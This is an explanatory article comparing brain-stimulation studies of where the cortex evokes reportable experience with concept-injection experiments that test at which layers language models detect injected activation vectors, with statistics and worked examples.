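# Where brain stimulation evokes experience, and at which layers language models detect injected concepts

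## The two experiments and the terms they share

Intracranial electrical stimulation (iES) is a clinical procedure that passes a small current through electrodes on or in an awake patient's brain, usually before epilepsy surgery. Concept injection is a much newer technique that adds a pattern of numbers representing a concept to a language model's internal activity while the model answers a question. Both procedures change a system's internal activity at a chosen place and rely on a report, which depends heavily on that place. Current in areas devoted to vision, touch or movement often evokes something the patient notices, while current near the front of the brain seldom does. Language models report an injected concept only at some layers and strengths. Researchers have used the brain results to argue about theories of consciousness, and the model results have raised questions about consciousness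 in machines.

### One trial of each kind

A stimulation trial takes place in a hospital, with a patient whose surgeons have already implanted tens to hundreds of electrode contacts to find where the seizures begin. A clinician picks two neighboring contacts and passes current between them, typically at 50 Hz (fifty pulses a second) and between 2 and 10 milliamperes, a range found safe in practice. The clinician then asks an open question such as "Did you experience any change?" and follows up if the patient says yes. In a sham trial, the clinician asks the same question without delivering any current. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021), in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, describe this as the usual procedure.

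The injection trial comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The model reads a message from a researcher who claims that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" To inject a thought, a program adds the vector for one word to the model's activations at one layer, from the line break before that question until the end of the reply. When the word was "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. When nothing was injected, it replied that it detected no injected thought.

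Clinicians use stimulation to learn which tissue a patient needs for movement, sensation or speech, so that the surgeon can spare it. They did not design it to study consciousness. The patient can be awake because the brain has no pain receptors, according to a textbook chapter from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM). Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, gathered reports in this way from 1,537 cortical sites in 67 patients. According to *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, which reuses their data, 1,476 of those sites were stimulated from the surface of the brain and only 61 through probes that penetrate it, so coverage was probably thinner on the walls of the cortical folds than on their crowns.

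Electrical stimulation is imprecise. Current passed between two adjacent contacts stays fairly local, but current passed between a single contact and a distant reference electrode spreads over a larger field. Raccah and colleagues concede that, even with adjacent contacts, nobody knows whether the pulses mainly excite the neurons beneath, inhibit them, or do some of each. All the people stimulated in this literature are also patients with serious illnesses.

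### The parts of the cortex

The cortex is the folded sheet that covers the two hemispheres of the brain. Unimodal cortex is the part tied to one sense or to movement. The visual areas are in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head. The main area for touch is the postcentral gyrus, a strip in the parietal lobe. Hearing depends on the upper part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. The motor areas form the rear part of the frontal lobe, just in front of the touch strip.

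Selimbeyoglu and Parvizi (2010) reviewed a century of reports in *Electrical stimulation of the human brain* and found effects that mostly fit this layout. Occipital stimulation made patients see flashing lights, colors or simple shapes. Stimulating the touch strip caused sensations on the opposite side of the body, and the sites along the strip followed the order of the body's parts. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe made patients hear dripping water, music or voices.

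Association areas, or transmodal cortex, combine many kinds of information. They take up much of the parietal and temporal lobes and the front of the frontal lobe. Two of them come up repeatedly in what follows:

- **Prefrontal cortex** is the frontal lobe in front of the motor areas. As the stimulation literature counts it, it includes the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the hemisphere.
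- **Posteromedial cortex** is the rear part of that inner face, where the two hemispheres look at each other. It consists mainly of the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex.

Selimbeyoglu and Parvizi found few reports from the posteromedial region, which is harder to reach with electrodes than the brain's outer surface. The preprint *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* has since covered the cingulate cortex and the precuneus with the standard 50 Hz protocol. Its trials with and without a reported effect did not differ in current or duration, so weaker stimulation does not explain why some trials had no reported effect.

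### Layers, the residual stream and the injected vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and sends this list through a stack of layers numbered from input to output. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The list is therefore a running sum, and its name is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for the sum after layer ℓ, then

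h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (what layer ℓ computes from this token and the tokens before it).

After the last layer, the model turns the sum into probabilities for the next token. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

This design determines which layers an injection can affect. A vector added after layer 20 stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it, and every layer from 21 upward can respond to it. Attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier tokens, also carries its effects to later tokens, again only above layer 20. The injection can affect the lower layers only through the words the model writes, which are fed back in as new input.

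The injection itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. To compute v, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for other words put in the same prompt, which removes what the prompts have in common. The 2025 web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists 100 of these baseline words, from "desks" to "enigmas", and 50 words used as injected concepts.

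A toy model with three numbers per token shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt about bread produces (1, 4, 0) and the baseline prompts average (1, 2, 1). Then

v = (1, 4, 0) − (1, 2, 1) = (0, 2, −1).

Let the activation during the trial be h = (3, 1, 2). Injection at strength 2 gives

h′ = (3, 1, 2) + 2 × (0, 2, −1) = (3, 5, 0),

and strength 4 gives (3, 9, −2). The first number stays put because bread does not differ from the baseline there. At strength 4 the added vector has a length of about 8.9, against 3.7 for the original activation, so most of what the next layer receives is injection.

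Real vectors are much longer lists. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each vector for the model Gemma3-27B has 5,376 numbers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses another way to compute v, taking the main direction of difference across many pairs of prompts, where one prompt asks the model to talk about the concept and the other asks it to talk about anything. A simple way to check whether a vector represents its concept is to add it to the model. If the "cat" vector works, the model starts to talk about cats unprompted.

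Any comparison between papers or layers depends on how injection strength is defined, and a strength value means little without that definition. Macar and colleagues multiply the raw difference v by α, as in the toy example. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) normalizes the vector first. Rubin and colleagues normalize it and then rescale it to the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise sets strength relative to the original activation. In the toy model, if h is the typical activation and vectors are normalized to length one, "strength 2" would add a vector of length 4.5 using the raw difference, 2 using the normalized vector, and 7.5 using the rescaled vector.

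Lindsey also takes v from the same layer at which he injects it, as do several later studies. If layer 40 gives better results than layer 10, the reason may be that layer 40 holds a cleaner representation of the concept, or that the layers above it make better use of the added vector. Lindsey notes this ambiguity, which limits what layer-by-layer results can show about any one layer.

### Scoring the reports

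| | Stimulation | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A site, meaning a pair of neighboring contacts | A layer |
| Size | Current in milliamperes | Strength α |
| Control trial | Sham: no current | No vector added |
| Detection | The patient notices an effect | The model claims that something was injected |
| Identification | No counterpart | The model names the injected concept |
| False positive | A reported effect on a sham trial | A claimed injection on a control trial |

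Identification has no counterpart in brain stimulation because nobody knows beforehand what a given current should evoke. An experimenter who injects "bread" into a language model can check whether the model names bread, but a neurologist whose patient reports a blue star can only compare that report with what is generally known about that part of the cortex.

The two experiments also count successes differently. A brain site is responsive if stimulation there produced an effect the patient could report, and silent if no safe current produced one. The elicitation rate is the share of stimulated sites that are responsive. For models, the detection rate is the share of trials in which the model detects the injected concept, usually across many concepts at one layer. One success is therefore enough to count a site as responsive, while a layer at which the model detects one concept in fifty has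 a detection rate of 2 percent.

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the reply is coherent, claims an injected thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before the concept word appears. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. The rule about order excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one such reply, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, abruptly used the word "amphitheaters" in its next sentence, and then changed its answer. An injected concept can also influence a reply without being detected. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

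Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, score detection and identification separately. They first check whether a reply claims an injection, then sort the claims into correct, wrong and vague. They exclude incoherent replies from their rates, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures. High injection strengths garble many replies, so excluding those replies can raise the detection rate considerably. Lederman and Mahowald's percentages therefore do not measure quite the same thing as Lindsey's.

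Control trials produced few false alarms in either field. Patients almost never report an effect after sham stimulation. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 control trials with Anthropic's production models, though some variants trained to avoid refusals had many. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 control trials with the open model Qwen3-235B or in 50 with Llama 3.1 405B. With only 30 trials, a model with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would still produce none about 4 percent of the time.

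### Two theories of consciousness

Global workspace theory holds that much of the brain's processing runs unconsciously in local circuits, and that content becomes conscious when a widely connected network amplifies it and makes it available across the brain. In the theory's neuronal version, this network spans prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate association areas, and content enters it in a sudden surge of activity called ignition. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the theory in these terms, and leading proponents of both theories it tests helped write it.

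Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and try to work out what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects a system has within itself, provided that structure does not reduce to the structures of separate parts. On anatomical grounds, they place the main substrate of consciousness in the parietal, occipital and lateral temporal lobes, which they call the posterior hot zone. The theories thus disagree about whether prefrontal cortex is part of what makes a perception conscious, so both camps are interested in stimulation at the front of the brain.

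### What a report is evidence of

Experimenters studying human consciousness typically infer it from a person's ability to report an experience, as Melloni and colleagues acknowledge. The inference is reasonable for a stimulated patient, who has the same kind of brain as the listener and learned words like "light" and "tingling" in connection with light and tingling. The sham trials also show that the question alone seldom prompts a yes. Silence is weaker evidence that the patient felt nothing, since a patient may overlook a faint effect or not think it worth mentioning. Raccah and colleagues consider that risk small because patients have described even subtle effects in detail, but in the cases they cite, the patient did notice something.

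Language models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so they can fluently describe noticing a thought whether or not anything inside them matches the description. Lederman and Mahowald give two examples from Qwen. Of the 4,733 times it claimed an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 3,542 times. When a concept was injected at layer 30 and strength 6, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. At the same setting, it said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so those answers are not all noise. Even so, interpreting a model's yes requires controls that aren't needed for a patient's.

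A model may also be able to answer correctly without any general view of its own workings. Rubin and colleagues disturbed one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. When the model was still untrained, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. The architecture alone carries a trace of the disturbance forward, and a model could learn to use this trace.

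Philosophers separate phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and report. Lindsey says that his results could count as evidence of a form of access consciousness but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. The argument about the brain concerns phenomenal consciousness, and there the location of an effect is hard to interpret. A patch of cortex might support an experience that arises elsewhere, just as blood flow makes experience possible without being part of it. Current also changes activity beyond the tissue it enters. In animals, stimulating the primary visual cortex alters activity in the visual areas connected to it. Similarly, a vector injected into a language model reaches every layer above the one where it enters. This raises the question of whether the place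 of an intervention shows where experience, or access to a state, arises.

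## How often stimulation evokes a report in each part of the cortex

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield pioneered the systematic mapping of what stimulation evokes in awake patients. He pooled data from hundreds of patients into maps, the best known of which shows the order of body parts along the motor and touch strips. He also stimulated the insula, a patch of cortex hidden beneath the folds at the side of the brain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* recounts that he obtained responses from 82 points there in 36 patients, and that most were stomach effects such as nausea or bodily ones such as tingling.

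Maps of this kind record the sites where stimulation had an effect. Calculating an elicitation rate also requires a count of the silent sites, where stimulation had no effect. A review of published effects, such as *Electrical stimulation of the human brain*, can't provide that count unless the original papers listed those sites. Surgeons and physiologists knew that silent sites existed. In *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, Kieran Fox traces the observation of silent prefrontal regions back to an 1890 lecture. When he arrived at Stanford University, the laboratory there had just found that stimulating one set of association areas seemed to do nothing. He and his colleagues decided to map every effect the laboratory had ever recorded, along with every null result.

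### What counted as a response

The neurologist Josef Parvizi carried out all the stimulation, between 2008 and 2018. Of 119 patients admitted for recording, Fox and colleagues included the 67 who had a stimulation session and the brain scans needed to locate their electrodes. They made this selection before coding any responses. The patients had no task. If a patient noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current step by step until an effect appeared or he reached the safe limit, so a site where no effect appeared had usually received several stimulations.

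A reported effect had to pass four checks. The site could not be in epileptic tissue or in tissue the surgeon later removed. The current could not have set off a seizure or an after-discharge (a burst of abnormal activity that outlasts the stimulation). A repeat at the same site had to produce the same or a very similar effect, and a sham trial there had to produce no false report. Parvizi repeated stimulations whenever time and clinical needs allowed.

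The 1,537 "sites" in this study are single electrode contacts, although current always passed between two of them. For example, if contacts a, b and c lay in a row, and stimulating b and c together evoked tingling but stimulating a and b did nothing, the team coded a and b as silent and only c as responsive. When no overlapping pair showed which contact was responsible, the team could code both as responsive based on a single effect. Neighboring contacts are therefore not independent observations, and the sample carries less information than 1,537 independent observations would.

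Parvizi also gave 116 sham stimulations, and patients reported an effect after 11 of them, or 9.5 percent. Fox and colleagues consider this rate low and conclude that patients are very good at telling evoked experiences from background thoughts. The rate would still matter if a single report counted as a response, since the lowest response rate in any of the seven networks was only about 21 percent. Requiring a repeated report greatly reduces this problem, because two independent false alarms in a row would occur about 0.9 percent of the time. However, the false reports were probably not independent, since one patient produced five of the 11 and six others produced one each. Parvizi also gave shams particularly after unusual or intense effects, so they were not a random sample of trials. The same group's later preprint, *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*,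 gives a figure of 3 reports in 1,837 trials, but does not make clear whether all of those trials were shams.

### Rates in seven networks

Fox and colleagues sorted the contacts by intrinsic network instead of by lobe. An intrinsic network is a set of areas whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests in a scanner. A single network may have parts in several lobes. They assigned each contact to the nearest network in an atlas made from scans of 1,000 healthy people.

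| Network | Main locations | Responsive contacts | All contacts | Elicitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Motor and touch strips, upper temporal lobe | 159 | 291 | 54.6% |
| Visual | Occipital lobe | 94 | 182 | 51.7% |
| Salience | Middle cingulate cortex, patches of the frontal and parietal lobes | 104 | 210 | 49.5% |
| Dorsal attention | Upper parietal lobe, rear of the frontal lobe | 28 | 71 | 39.4% |
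| Frontoparietal | Outer surface of the prefrontal and parietal lobes | 54 | 169 | 32.0% |
| Limbic | Orbitofrontal cortex, tip of the temporal lobe | 47 | 195 | 24.1% |
| Default | Inner prefrontal cortex, posteromedial cortex, parts of the outer parietal and temporal lobes | 87 | 419 | 20.8% |
| All | | 573 | 1,537 | 37.3% |

Even in the visual and somatomotor networks, stimulation evoked no report at nearly half of the contacts. A responsive area is therefore one where stimulation often evokes a report, and a single contact without one is weak evidence about the surrounding area.

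A finer version of the atlas divides the cortex into 17 networks, which widens the range of response rates. Stimulation evoked a report at 35 of 52 contacts (67.3 percent) in the network with the highest rate and at 24 of 149 (16.1 percent) in the one with the lowest. Some of these networks contain few contacts. The highest rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if we treat its 52 contacts as independent.

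The size of the contrast depends on how one expresses it. Pooling the two networks tied most closely to sense and movement gives

visual + somatomotor: (94 + 159) / (182 + 291) = 253 / 473 = 53.5%.

Pooling the two at the other end gives

default + limbic: (87 + 47) / (419 + 195) = 134 / 614 = 21.8%.

The response rate for the sensory and motor pair is about 2.5 times the rate for the association pair. The odds of a response, meaning responsive contacts divided by silent ones, are 253/220 = 1.15 for the sensory and motor pair and 134/480 = 0.28 for the association pair, so the odds ratio is about 4.1. Its 95 percent interval would run from about 3.2 to 5.4 if contacts were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because contacts cluster within patients. The fourfold difference that Fox and colleagues describe is a ratio of rates between the extremes of the 17-network version (67.3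 against 16.1 percent), which is a larger contrast than an odds ratio of four between the pooled groups.

The ordering is fairly stable within the Stanford data. The team recalculated the network rates from each half of the patients, from random halves of the contacts, and from the inner and outer surfaces of the brain separately. The rates from every subset correlated with the full results at 0.79 or higher. The general trend also appeared within three patients whose electrodes covered at least six of the seven networks. But all these checks rely on the same neurologist's procedure, so they don't test whether another hospital would find the same ordering.

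Stimulation evoked a report more often at contacts in the right hemisphere (43.4 percent) than in the left (34.6 percent). This difference has no ready explanation, and Fox and colleagues want to see it replicated before anyone relies on it.

### The principal gradient

The networks in the table are discrete groups, but the rates fall in steps that suggest a continuous scale. Fox and colleagues tested this with the principal gradient, which gives each point on the cortex a position between two extremes. To compute it, researchers scan people at rest and record how strongly each point's activity correlates with activity everywhere else. These correlations form the point's connectivity profile. The principal gradient is the axis along which the profiles differ most, so points with similar profiles lie close together on it. Visual, touch and motor areas lie at its low end, and the default network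 at its high end.

This scale does not draw on stimulation results, so its close agreement with them is informative. Average gradient position and the share of silent contacts correlate at r = 0.96 across the seven networks and at r = 0.82 across the 17 networks.

With only seven points, the 95 percent interval for the first correlation is wide, running from 0.75 to 0.99. Each point is also a network mean, which smooths away the differences between contacts, and a correlation between means can be much stronger than one across individual contacts. The 0.96 therefore does not measure how accurately gradient position predicts the outcome at a single site.

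The ordering is unlikely to be due to chance. When the seven networks are ranked by gradient position, the response rate falls at every step except from the dorsal attention network to the salience network, where it rises. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven networks are at least this orderly. The finer atlas has a larger exception, in which the network ranked thirteenth of 17 on the gradient had a response rate of 49.0 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for the network ranked third.

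A regression over 1,434 individual contacts avoids the averaging. It allowed for differences between patients, and silent contacts again had higher gradient values. The reported test has 55 degrees of freedom, far more than a single predictor would need, so its very large statistic probably also reflects differences between patients. The result supports the direction of the relation but does not show how much of the outcome the gradient alone predicts.

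### Rarer effects of more kinds

The type of response also changed along the gradient. Fox and colleagues sorted responses into eight categories: bodily sensation and movement, vision, smell, balance, emotion, language, memory, and internal bodily states such as a change in heart rate. Three people coded the reports and checked them against video without knowing where each electrode was.

In the visual network, 87.2 percent of effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network, 89.3 percent were sensations or movements. Patients described flickers, "firecrackers" on one side of their vision, or fingers closing by themselves. Stimulating the association networks produced fewer effects, but of more kinds, including emotions and memories that stimulating sensory and motor sites rarely or never produced.

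The measure of variety was the number of categories that appeared at least once in a network. It correlated with gradient position at 0.77 over seven networks and 0.51 over 17, and both intervals have a lower bound of 0.04. A network with more responses has more chances to show a rare category, which should favor the sensory networks. Adjusting for the number of responsive contacts raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.58.

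Errors at the borders between networks could have the opposite effect and inflate the figures for association networks. Many effects in these networks came from contacts near a boundary, and the atlas places boundaries less reliably than centers. If a contact that evokes a visual effect is wrongly assigned to the default network, it raises that network's response rate and may add a category to its count of effect types. Fox and colleagues therefore suspect that stimulating association networks evokes effects even less often than their table indicates. By the same reasoning, some of the variety of effects attributed to association networks may come from neighboring networks.

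### Sensory against association, or back against front

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and a leading supporter of integrated information theory, presented these results to a wide readership in Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*. He first describes them as a difference between sensory or motor areas and areas for higher cognition. He then restates this as a difference between the back of the cortex, where electrodes were more likely to evoke something, and the front. From there he argues that experience originates mainly in the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. (He also writes that patients felt nothing during sham stimulation, which is at odds with the 11 false reports.)

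The restatement changes the claim. The two descriptions agree about a large part of the map, because much of the front of the brain is association cortex and the main visual areas are at the back. They differ on motor cortex, which is in the frontal lobe but which the network scheme groups with the senses, and on the association areas at the back.

The somatomotor network has the highest response rate of the seven networks. It straddles the central sulcus, the groove that separates the frontal lobe from the parietal lobe, so some of its 159 responsive contacts are in the motor cortex of the frontal lobe. Those contacts count against a simple rule that stimulating the front evokes no reports. A defender of the back–front reading could fairly reply that "front" means prefrontal cortex, and that a twitch or an urge to move is a poor example of experience anyway, but this reply divides the cortex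 by function instead of position.

The network table also can't give a rate for prefrontal cortex, because the frontoparietal and default networks both include regions outside it. The frontoparietal network spans prefrontal and parietal cortex, and stimulation evoked a report at 54 of its 169 contacts, well below the rate for the visual network. The default network's low rate combines prefrontal contacts with contacts further back. Koch puts the rate at no more than about one in five for the outer and the inner forward parts of prefrontal cortex, which is close to the rate for the default network as a whole.

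Stimulating association cortex at the back of the brain is a more informative test. In *Direct cortical stimulation of human posteromedial cortex*, Foster and Parvizi (2017) analyzed 885 stimulations in 25 patients with electrodes over posteromedial cortex and its surroundings. Stimulation just above the region reliably caused movements or bodily sensations, and stimulation just below it caused visual effects. Inside the region, they found no effect that a patient reported or an observer could see. The tissue was working, because in every patient some of the sites where stimulation had no such effect had shown clear electrical responses while the patient recalled events from their own life.

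This result is hard to fit to a back–front rule. The region lies well behind the central sulcus, between two zones where stimulation readily evokes reports, yet stimulating it evoked reports as rarely as stimulating anywhere at the front. The result does fit the network scheme, in which the region is a core part of the default network.

The absence of effects in that finding depends on where the region ends. An earlier conference abstract, *Functional mapping of the posteromedial cortex in conscious human subjects* (Foster and Parvizi, 2012), reported on 552 stimulations in 15 patients. Inside the region, 128 stimulations had no effect and 13.7 percent had one, which implies roughly 20 effects in 148 stimulations. All of these effects resembled the sensory and motor effects found outside the region, and Foster and Parvizi attributed them to current spreading across the border. This explanation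 is plausible, but it would be stronger if they had measured the spread.

Later work found a responsive area nearby. *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023) describes nine patients with electrodes on both sides of the posteromedial region. In all nine, stimulating particular sites in the front part of the precuneus changed their sense of their body or its place in space. Those sites lay outside the default network. The lack of reports therefore applies to part of the posteromedial region, not to every association area on the inner surface.

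A separate team also saw no effect when mapping association networks in the usual way, with patients at rest, but found that stimulation changed performance on a creativity task (*The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*). Similarly, the Society for Neuroscience's *Deep Brain Stimulation Modifies Memory* (2019) describes patients who recalled fewer words after stimulation of the posterior cingulate cortex. An area can therefore have a low elicitation rate, meaning that patients at rest rarely notice an effect, even when stimulation disrupts the area's function.

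### Larger samples since the Stanford map

Several later collections have more patients or denser coverage of one region, but few count responses in a way that allows comparison. *Mapping critical cortical hubs and white matter pathways by direct electrical stimulation* includes 1,162 cortical responses, across 16 kinds of function, from 256 patients who were awake during surgery. That is almost four times the number of patients in the Stanford collection. Because it is a collection of responses, it shows where functions lie but not how often stimulating each area evokes a response.

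In *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole*, Novitskaya and Schulze-Bonhage (2026) studied the temporal pole, the tip of the temporal lobe, in 50 patients, and 66 percent of them reported at least one symptom. Fox and colleagues found a rate of 24.1 percent for the limbic network, which includes the temporal pole. Most of the gap may come from a difference in what the two studies counted. The 66 percent is a share of patients, and each patient had about three stimulation trials. If every trial had an independent 30 percent chance of evoking a symptom, about 67 percent of patients would report at least one.

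The share of silent electrodes varies widely over short distances in the insula, which Fox and colleagues left out because their method could not place deep contacts on the surface map. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulation evoked no report at 81 of 93 electrodes (87 percent) at the insula's front pole. In the three other regions, the silent share was 59.8, 41.8 and 29.8 percent. The insula does have a quiet zone at the front, but the whole insula is much smaller than the division Koch has in mind.

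The cingulate cortex offers a better test of position, because it runs along the inner surface of the brain from the prefrontal lobe almost to the occipital lobe. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, examined 1,141 sites there in 234 patients at a Beijing hospital. They counted 528 sites as responsive, or 46 percent. Their count includes sites where the current caused an after-discharge or a seizure, which the Stanford team would have excluded. They recorded 177 after-discharges and 13 seizures, and these were unevenly distributed. Removing them as if each had been the only response at its site gives a minimum rate for the rest:

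| Part of the cingulate cortex | Sites | Responsive as counted | Minimum without after-discharges and seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front (areas A32sg, A32p) | 331 | 27% | 18% |
| Middle (A24rv, A24cd, A23c) | 465 | 57% | 45% |
| Rear (A23d, A23v) | 345 | 51% | 21% |

The rear seems almost twice as responsive as the front in the raw counts, and much of that difference comes from the rear's 102 after-discharges. Without them, the rear's response rate falls to between 21 and 28 percent, where the upper figure assumes that every symptom recorded there came from a different site. The front and rear then have fairly similar rates, and the middle has a higher rate than either. The comparison is still rough, because Deng and colleagues had patients count aloud to test speech and memory, which could reveal effects that a resting patient would miss.

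*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* reports a similar pattern under the stricter Stanford rules, in 660 sites across the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 patients. Response rates were highest in the area its atlas labels the caudal anterior cingulate, at 71 percent on the left and 58 percent on the right. They were lowest in the isthmus, at the rear end of the cingulate, at 9 percent on the left and 6 percent on the right. By network, sites in the salience network responded 58 percent of the time and those in the default network 10 percent. Responsive and unresponsive sites were also only millimeters apart, so even a network's average can be a poor predictor of whether stimulating one site will evoke a report.

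## What prefrontal stimulation evokes when it evokes anything

Prefrontal stimulation seldom evokes a report, and those it does evoke come mostly from a few regions. Raccah and colleagues compiled these reports by region, excluding movements. Many of their sources describe only one or a few patients, so the few larger series better indicate how often effects occur.

The kind of effect matters as much as its frequency. Stimulation may add an experience, such as a smell with no source, or alter something the patient already perceives, such as the doctor's face. According to global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex helps make ordinary perceptions conscious, so changes to existing perceptions are the important effects for that theory.

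### The frontal pole and the inner surface

The frontal pole is the foremost part of the brain, directly behind the forehead. Raccah and colleagues know of no published case in which stimulating it changed a patient's experience, and every contact there in the Stanford map was silent. They also know of no reported effect from stimulating the anteromedial prefrontal cortex, the neighboring part of the brain's inner surface. Penfield obtained a variety of effects elsewhere but never described anything except movement from prefrontal stimulation.

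In the largest separate series for the inner surface, Trevisi and colleagues (2018) stimulated various medial prefrontal regions in 36 patients and found no change in sensory experience. A series of that size can miss a rare effect. If one patient in 20 were susceptible, a group of 36 would include no susceptible patients about 16 percent of the time. But the result agrees with the Stanford data and comes from a different group.

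### Orbitofrontal cortex

Early reports of stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, describe tingling, muscle twitches, and sensations in the stomach or behind the breastbone. In one patient, described in 1964, stimulation evoked memories, hallucinations and changes in personality. Nobody has reproduced those effects in a larger group or with modern methods of locating electrodes.

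The Stanford group published a more thorough study in 2018, covering 172 orbitofrontal sites in 22 patients. As Raccah and colleagues summarize it, stimulation had an effect at 17 percent of the sites, or about 29. Patients reported smells, tastes, mixtures of the two, and bodily sensations. Emotion often accompanied the smell or taste, and patients occasionally felt an emotion such as sadness without any sensation. No patient reported a visual change. Stimulation most often had an effect in the middle and rear of the region, and it had none at the foremost sites, which belong to the frontal pole.

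The smells may not all come from the cortex. The olfactory bulb and tract, which carry signals from the nose, lie against the underside of the frontal lobe. *Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* describes a study of 16 children with epilepsy in which stimulation low on the inner side of the frontal lobe evoked smells in 11, but only near the bulb or tract. Most of the children smelled something unpleasant, such as smoke or garbage. Penfield's patients had similarly smelled burnt rubber or manure when he stimulated the bulb directly.

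Yih, Beam and colleagues (2019), in *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation*, tried to avoid this problem by excluding smells evoked along the midline of the brain's lower surface. They refer readers to the 2018 study for details, which suggests that it did the same. Current reaching the olfactory pathway could explain some of the remaining smells, but it is a poor explanation for sadness or anger.

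Rao and colleagues (2018) found that stimulating the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex improved mood in patients with moderate to severe depression, while stimulating the inner part had no significant effect.

### Anterior cingulate cortex

Stimulating the anterior cingulate produces a wider range of effects. Patients have reported urges to move or laugh, stomach sensations, pain, anxiety, fear, and a false sense of motion. Stimulation can also change pulse and blood pressure, or make a patient smile.

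The best-known reports come from two patients whom Parvizi and colleagues (2013) stimulated in the anterior midcingulate cortex. Both felt that a challenge was coming and that they had to get through it. One compared the feeling to driving into a storm and, when asked whether it was unpleasant, said it was "more of a positive thing" that made him want to push harder. The other said, "I have to fight it," and felt sure he would not give up. Neither described any change in what he saw or heard.

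These cases reappear in later papers from the same laboratory. Yih and colleagues list a 50-year-old man, probably the first of the two patients, who had a foreboding feeling like "driving into a storm" when the current rose from 4 to 6 milliamperes. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* also includes data from the 2013 paper among its sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus. The three papers are therefore not independent confirmations of a "will to persevere".

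The preprint shows that complex experiences are fairly common in this part of the brain. Stimulation evoked a simple sensation or movement in a particular body part at 15.6 percent of the sites, and a complex bodily experience at 12.7 percent. But the complex group includes both sensations of floating from the precuneus and foreboding from the cingulate. At about five sites, patients said their vision blurred or they lost mental focus. Blurred vision would be a change to ongoing perception, but the category also includes lost focus, so we can't tell from the count how often vision changed.

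The most responsive area in the preprint corresponds roughly to the anterior midcingulate. Stimulation there had an effect at more than half of the sites in each hemisphere. Definitions of the prefrontal cortex differ on whether to include this area, so whether the prefrontal cortex as a whole counts as "silent" depends partly on the definition used.

The evidence is weaker farther forward and lower down. Mayberg and colleagues (2005) treated severe depression with electrodes implanted in the subgenual cingulate, which lies below the front bend of the fibers that join the hemispheres. Six patients described feelings such as "connectedness" and "calmness". A later trial at several hospitals failed to reproduce these effects.

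### Does a stronger current produce a stronger feeling?

A patient expecting an effect may mistake a passing mood for one. But if the current causes the feeling, changing the current should change the feeling. Yih and colleagues looked for this relationship in the records of 18 patients, chosen from 129 because a clinician had varied the current or the pulse frequency at sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate or the insula.

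Stimulation evoked an experience at 65 of the 140 contacts, or 46 percent. The rate in the larger orbitofrontal study was 17 percent, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 46 percent covers three regions and includes only patients whose stimulation settings had been varied. A clinician has more reason to vary the settings once a patient has noticed something.

The kind of experience depended on the region:

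| Region | Bodily and visceral sensations | Smells and tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate | 75% | 0% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 25% | 75% |
| Insula | 62% | 31% |

The remaining experiences in the cingulate and insula were emotions without any sensation. Moving the stimulation by 5 to 10 millimeters eliminated the experience or changed it to a different kind, which would be surprising if patients were just reporting their moods. Across all three regions, 58 percent of the experiences were unpleasant and 15 percent were pleasant.

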